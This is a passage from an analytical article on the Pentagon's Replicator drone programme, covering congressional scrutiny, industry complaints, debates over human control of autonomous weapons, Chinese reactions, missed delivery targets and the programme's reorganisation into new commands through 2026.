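Gallagher asked whether the military could overcome the distances in the Pacific by storing drones near Taiwan in advance. Clark said this was "very feasible" and suggested Luzon in the Philippines, Japan's Sakishima Islands or Taiwan itself. This would largely solve the range problem, provided the governments agreed and the stocks survived the first Chinese missile attacks.

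Representative Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked when Replicator would match what Ukraine was already doing. Scharre said it would not on any current timeline. Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month, so even 5,000 Replicator systems would have replaced only about two weeks of losses. But many of those drones were cheap commercial models, which would be of limited use over the open Pacific.

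### Secrecy and an angry December

Companies mostly wanted to know what the Pentagon would buy and how they could apply. When a member of Congress asked one defence executive for his opinion of Replicator in mid-November, the executive called it "baseless PR spin". Some venture capitalists were advising their companies to stay away until there were more details. Many drone-makers were expanding production, but none told Defense News that Replicator was the reason. Rob Lehman of Saronic, which makes robotic boats, said a company that waited for a contract before expanding would probably miss the deadline.

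Hicks met industry leaders off the record in California in mid-December and came back encouraged. The following weekend *Politico* ran an article headlined "'Disorganized and Confusing': Lawmakers, Industry Rip Pentagon Plans for Drones". According to Hicks and Sherman, at least three executives who had attended the Replicator meeting complained to the reporter anonymously, although the article also quoted two leading Republicans who were more supportive.

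Christian Brose, an executive at the drone-maker Anduril and a former Senate aide, replied on LinkedIn the next day. He accused the unnamed critics of "adding bad form to bad thinking" and told them, with an obscenity, to help or keep quiet. Other chief executives called Doug Beck at DIU to say the article was unfair. All these executives had business interests at stake, and Anduril was an obvious candidate for Replicator contracts. Brose also had doubts, and Defense News quoted him that same week asking whether Replicator would "turn into a meaningful procurement program".

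Sam Gray, who ran a network of defence technology firms called the Silicon Valley Defense Group, thought some of the complaints were hypocritical. People had told the Pentagon for years to move faster and accept more uncertainty, and now that it was trying to, they were demanding more details. This is partly fair, but a start-up deciding whether to build a factory needs to know roughly what its customer wants.

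Hicks said in November that the Pentagon's silence was meant "to create dilemmas" for Beijing, and that she might never announce which systems she had chosen. The silence also had a practical reason. Hicks did not approve the first systems until just before Christmas, so for most of the autumn nobody could say which ones Replicator would buy.

The Senate was part of the reason Hicks did not discuss money. Hicks and Sherman write that she was considering using a $1 billion fund that House appropriators wanted to give DIU. She did not mention it in public because senators tended to resist such funds and might have been more likely to block this one if they knew she wanted it for Replicator.

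Hicks and Sherman now concede that being open earlier about the total cost and the funding strategy "may have smoothed over or even prevented some public criticisms", though they still defend withholding details of the systems. The concession seems right. When the Pentagon did publish the $1 billion total, it kept the individual budget lines classified, so it could probably have given a rough total in the autumn without helping China much.

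### Who would control the weapons?

Arms-control and human rights groups objected instead that the deadline would rush dangerous technology into use. In *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) reported for the Arms Control Association that many analysts thought the necessary software was not fully developed and could cause "catastrophic accidents". People might lose control over events on the battlefield, and the machines might attack civilians by mistake. Klare does not mention escalation, but weapons that react to each other faster than commanders can intervene would presumably make it more likely.

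Some of the article's evidence fits Replicator poorly. Its main example of risky software was the Air Force's "collaborative combat aircraft", a large drone meant to fly alongside crewed jets. Klare thought Replicator might speed it up, but Hicks ruled that out in November. The article also quotes Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch saying that "outsourcing killing to machines" crosses a moral line. She told *The New York Times* this on 27 August, the day before the speech, so she was objecting to autonomous weapons in general.

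Bajak (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that Replicator would force the Pentagon to decide sooner which AI was trustworthy enough to use, including in weapons. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control. But experts told Bajak that faster data processing and direct communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially if the military used weapons in swarms. One person can approve each shot by a single drone, but could hardly do so for hundreds of drones attacking at once.

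This worry was still about the future. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, told Bajak that the Pentagon's existing AI mostly helped people make sense of information, and that there was "no AI running around on its own". A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally reviewing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, which its directive requires before it can field one.

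Hicks had given the Pentagon's main reply in her September speech, reported by The Hill: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop." This does not fully answer the critics, who were asking how much a person would decide after a weapon was launched. A commander can be responsible for launching a weapon that then finds its own target.

At the October hearing, Clark suggested that the Pentagon's rules would slow Replicator down. Commanders would need control systems that gave them a chance to decide whether a machine used lethal force, and building these was "not trivial". In written answers afterwards, he said that testing could be the hardest part of fielding the systems, though he thought the Pentagon could manage it in two years by relying more on simulation. Some of those running Replicator saw heavy testing as part of the problem. Aditi Kumar, a senior DIU official,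 said of procurement in general that accepting more risk did not come easily to a department that wanted to "test everything to death".

### What did China make of it?

On 31 August, three days after the speech, the Chinese state broadcaster China Central Television aired a 25-minute programme about the Pentagon's "plan against China". It showed a hologram of Hicks beside a newsreader in a virtual room overlooking the Pentagon. Hicks and Sherman describe the tone as by turns serious, hyperbolic and propagandistic. They took the programme as proof that Beijing was paying attention and that they had been right to say little.

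Other Chinese commentary was scornful. In August 2024 Hicks quoted Chinese reactions that called Replicator "wishful thinking", "impossible to achieve" and "a fantasy".

None of this is good evidence about deterrence. State television is aimed at the Chinese public, and a programme about an American threat is useful propaganda whether or not China's generals are worried. Chinese commentators' scorn is just as hard to interpret, because they had reason to belittle the plan whatever the PLA thought of it. The examples also come from Hicks and Sherman, who had an interest in showing that the speech had an effect in China.

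In October, Khanna asked the witnesses how much the announcement alone would deter China. Clark thought that it might start to "chip away" at Chinese leaders' confidence in an invasion, but that the effect would fade unless real machines followed and kept changing. Scharre recommended public demonstrations, which he thought would convince the Chinese military more than words. He recalled that the United States had tested a swarm of about a hundred drones at China Lake, California, several years earlier. China demonstrated its own swarm not long afterwards.

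## Did the Pentagon deliver what Hicks promised?

The Pentagon probably missed its target of "multiple thousands" by August 2025. According to the best public evidence, it had delivered hundreds of systems by June, with thousands more on order. The exact numbers are classified, and the Pentagon declined to give any when the deadline passed.

### From selection to delivery

The DISG held its first Replicator meeting on 28 September 2023, a month after the speech (Hicks and Sherman misprint the year as 2025). Before the next meeting in December, officials had to establish what commanders needed and match those needs with systems that the services nominated. The Pentagon usually does this in sequence, which can take one to two years, but Hicks's team did both steps at the same time. For instance, officials confirmed a requirement together on a secure call instead of passing a memo from a combatant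 command to the Joint Staff and then to a service.

Hicks approved the first batch shortly before Christmas and sent some other nominations back for more work. The Pentagon announced the batch on 6 May 2024. Part of the delay came from a problem that Hicks and Sherman admit they should have foreseen. Replicator needed a guide to which facts about it were secret, but DIU dealt in commercial technology and had no authority to classify information, so the Strategic Capabilities Office had to issue the guide. Troops received the first systems later in May, about nine months after the speech.

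The Pentagon announced a second batch on 13 November 2024. It included software to help different machines communicate and work together, which critics had expected to be the hardest part. Hicks funded that software centrally, but anyone who proposed a new drone or boat for this batch had to find the money themselves. By then more than 30 companies had won hardware or software contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence contractors.

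### What did it buy?

When the Pentagon announced the first batch, it named only one model, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a larger version of the attack drone Hicks had praised in Ukraine. Inkstick's *Pentagon’s Replicator Initiative Raises Questions* lists three more: Anduril's Altius-600 attack drone and two small reconnaissance aircraft, Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100.

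T.S. Allen, an Army officer who ran Replicator 1 at DIU until mid-2025, described other systems at an August 2025 event, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). They included robotic Navy boats and the Enterprise Test Vehicle, an Air Force project, still in development, to make long-range strikes cheaper.

Aditi Kumar, DIU's former second-in-command, told the same audience that the Switchblade was already "ready to scale". As she remembered it, AeroVironment had been making them "in the single digits". Replicator therefore seems to have done roughly what Hicks promised for this drone. It took a working system that the Pentagon bought in tiny numbers and paid for many more. But the Switchblade 600 flies only about 40 kilometres, less than a third of the width of the Taiwan Strait. It could help fight off a landing if troops already had it nearby.

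The full list of systems, their quantities, and the plans for using them are still secret. Some executives with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they did not know the target number.

### Hundreds or thousands?

Officials and others made very different kinds of claim about Replicator's progress:

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Hicks | Replicator is on track, and the first units have finished training |
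| 10 January 2025 | Hicks | "on track to meet our stated goal" |
| 18 June 2025 | Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor as secretary | "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands |
| 21 August 2025 | T.S. Allen | Hundreds delivered by the time he left in June, with thousands more on contract |
| 26 September 2025 | *The Wall Street Journal* | The programme is behind, and the Pentagon has moved it |
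| December 2025 | Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of Indo-Pacific Command | "very much alive" |
| June 2026 | Hicks and Sherman | "We cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough in time |

Allen's account is the most useful because he had run the effort and had reason to make it look good. He called the result "sort of mission accomplished", yet he put deliveries only in the hundreds after about 13 months. To reach even 2,000 by 28 August, the Pentagon would have had to deliver more than 1,000 systems in under three months.

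Allen may be the source for several other reports of "hundreds". The Congressional Research Service report of September 2025, as quoted by The Washington Times, cites "one former defense official". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) refers to several current and former officials but names only Allen. Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025), in *Is Replicator Replicable?*, cite a single DIU official and say that the hundreds were all Switchblades, whereas Allen had said "drones". The Washington Times spoke to a dozen people and also concluded that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds", which gives the figure some independent support.

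There is a little evidence that the Pentagon did deliver. Haley and his colleagues also write that DIU reported being on track, as of August 2025, to deliver the planned quantity. This is hard to reconcile with Allen's figures unless deliveries were about to rise sharply. Hegseth's testimony is compatible with either outcome, since "strides toward" a goal can fall well short of it. Paparo was describing simulations and live exercises, and gave no numbers. Hicks and Sherman suggest that the Pentagon may have reached the goal after the deadline, which is plausible given the orders Allen described.

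Asked for figures at the end of August 2025, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop only that the administration was ensuring the "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities". The lack of figures may suggest poor results, but the programme had always been secretive, and the Trump administration had little reason to celebrate a Biden initiative.

Systems on contract did not count towards the goal as Hicks had worded it, and a unit that receives a system may not be able to use it. But Allen described an Army brigade commander who had started with no modern drones, received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and found in exercises that they were among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour telling the Replicator team what still needed fixing. Allen thought that ground forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

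The promise of "multiple domains" is even harder to check. Allen expected the Navy to have probably the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s, well after the deadline. Kumar said the department was still testing ways to connect the systems and was "blowing up some boats" in the process. Neither said how many boats had been delivered.

### Why were deliveries slow?

According to Responsible Statecraft, the *Journal* reported that some systems were unreliable, while others were too expensive or too slow to make in the quantities the Pentagon wanted. It also reported trouble connecting them to existing command systems.

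People who had worked on Replicator gave The Washington Times several other explanations. Some said the procurement system was too slow to turn contracts into equipment within two years. Others blamed DIU for favouring new companies whose products were still prototypes. One former official said the Trump administration had treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority", and another said DIU had to buy drones itself when the services bought fewer during the change of administration. Hicks and Sherman also note that AeroVironment reported production shutdowns in early 2025 because of high winds and wildfires in California, though it was only one of several suppliers.

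The budget problems must also have hurt the program. In April 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million. That was half the planned total, with less than five months left before the deadline.

Some of the shortfall may have resulted from reasonable choices. Kumar said the team had deliberately backed some new companies that might not reach "hundreds or thousands" of systems in time, in order to build up the industry. The team also spent heavily on software, since thousands of machines would be of little use to a commander who could not coordinate them. Both decisions probably made Replicator more useful in the long run but made it harder to meet a target based on the number of machines.

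### Did the process work a second time?

The main test of Hicks's second goal, a repeatable process, was Replicator 2, which Secretary Austin launched on 27 September 2024 to defend important bases and concentrations of troops against small drones. Hicks and Grady consulted much more widely this time. They asked the services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands to examine several possible problems, then took a shortlist to Austin. Hicks called each service secretary before Austin signed the order, to avoid the complaints that had followed her speech.

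The Pentagon chose another problem within 13 months, as Hicks had said it would, but the rest of the process did not last as she had designed it. On 28 August 2025, exactly two years after the speech, Hegseth moved Replicator 2's resources into a new counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The name and mission stayed the same, but DIU and the DISG were no longer in charge. The task force announced its "first Replicator 2 purchase" in January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's order.

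Haley and colleagues, who interviewed 29 people, wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the methods were sustainable and repeatable. One of the researchers had worked at DIU, and they thanked its staff, so they were unlikely to be hostile. They named senior leaders' involvement as one reason Replicator worked. Relying on that involvement is a weakness in a process meant to outlast its founders, since the next deputy secretary may have other priorities. They also recommended a dedicated Replicator budget, which suggests that relying on existing programmes for money had not worked well enough to repeat.

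By November 2025 the DISG appeared to have been sidelined. Doug Beck, who had resigned from DIU in August, thought Hegseth's plans to speed up procurement would take its work "to the next level". The Pentagon disagreed, saying in a statement to The Washington Times (2025) that it had not used Replicator as a template and calling the initiative "one of many case studies" of how the department used to go around its own system. Both Beck and the Pentagon had an interest in their own version. Hicks had wanted to change how the whole department bought things, but its new leaders were describing her method as a workaround.

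### What happened to Replicator 1?

When DIU's two-year effort ended, the Pentagon transferred the entire Replicator 1 portfolio to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. According to WJBC, an Illinois radio station, the *Journal* reported that DAWG had less than two years to deliver. Some insiders feared the other services would find it harder to benefit from a programme run by special forces. Others said Replicator was always going to leave DIU, though nobody had known where it would go.

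DAWG also changed the emphasis. In Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the group was working with Paparo on larger one-way attack drones. Paparo insisted that only the name had changed and "the quality of it is the same". Larger drones suit the distances of the Pacific better than most of those the Pentagon had disclosed. In a March 2026 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, DAWG described its job as matching commanders' needs with technology and industrial capacity, which is close to what Hicks had asked DIU to do.

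Replicator's funding is harder to trace. The July 2025 budget law's $500 million for "all-domain attritable autonomous systems" is almost certainly for Replicator, because it matches the 2025 request and uses Hicks's own label. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the law also put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding Replicator 1's capabilities. They base the estimate on their knowledge of which budget lines had supported Replicator 1, and nobody outside government can check it.

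The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal year 2027, according to DefenseScoop. The group had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The request was more than 50 times Replicator's planned two-year budget, but it is poor evidence of how much Replicator had grown, because much of the money may have been for other work. The budget documents link $39.2 billion of a similar total for autonomous systems to Drone Dominance, a separate campaign.

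Hegseth began Drone Dominance in July 2025 to give small units large numbers of cheap drones. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) reports that the Pentagon asked companies that December whether they could make about 300,000. (The department had begun using "Department of War" as a secondary name.) Like Replicator, the campaign emphasizes quantity, but Michael treated the two as separate efforts. Drone Dominance has its own funding, and its authority comes from President Trump's orders. Hicks and Sherman believe Replicator "helped lay the foundation" for such plans, but the war in Ukraine could have led the Pentagon to the same idea without it.

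### A new command

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth put DAWG and the counter-drone task force under a single manager for uncrewed systems, who reports to the deputy secretary. His order, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), reunited the successors of Replicator 1 and Replicator 2 but does not mention Replicator. The manager can direct the services' spending and contracts for most uncrewed systems, whereas Hicks had left the services in charge of their own programmes. The order also gives the manager a route to the classification authority that DIU had lacked. Hegseth wrote that the United States had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale". Hicks had promised nearly three years earlier to do so within two years.

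Hegseth had told Congress in April that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, meaning one that sits within a larger military command. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) presented this as a sign that DAWG would be more permanent than Replicator. The command he announced on 30 September was more ambitious. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and will both buy and use drones. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a separate, smaller body that covers only Southern Command's region.

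The new command needs legislation, and its target date is 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test the new way of working. DIU's director, Owen West, is one of the team's two leaders, so the office that lost Replicator in 2025 will help design the larger organisation. Vincent does not say what will happen to DAWG. The new command could absorb it, since their work would overlap, but as of December 2026 the June order is the latest public information on DAWG's position.
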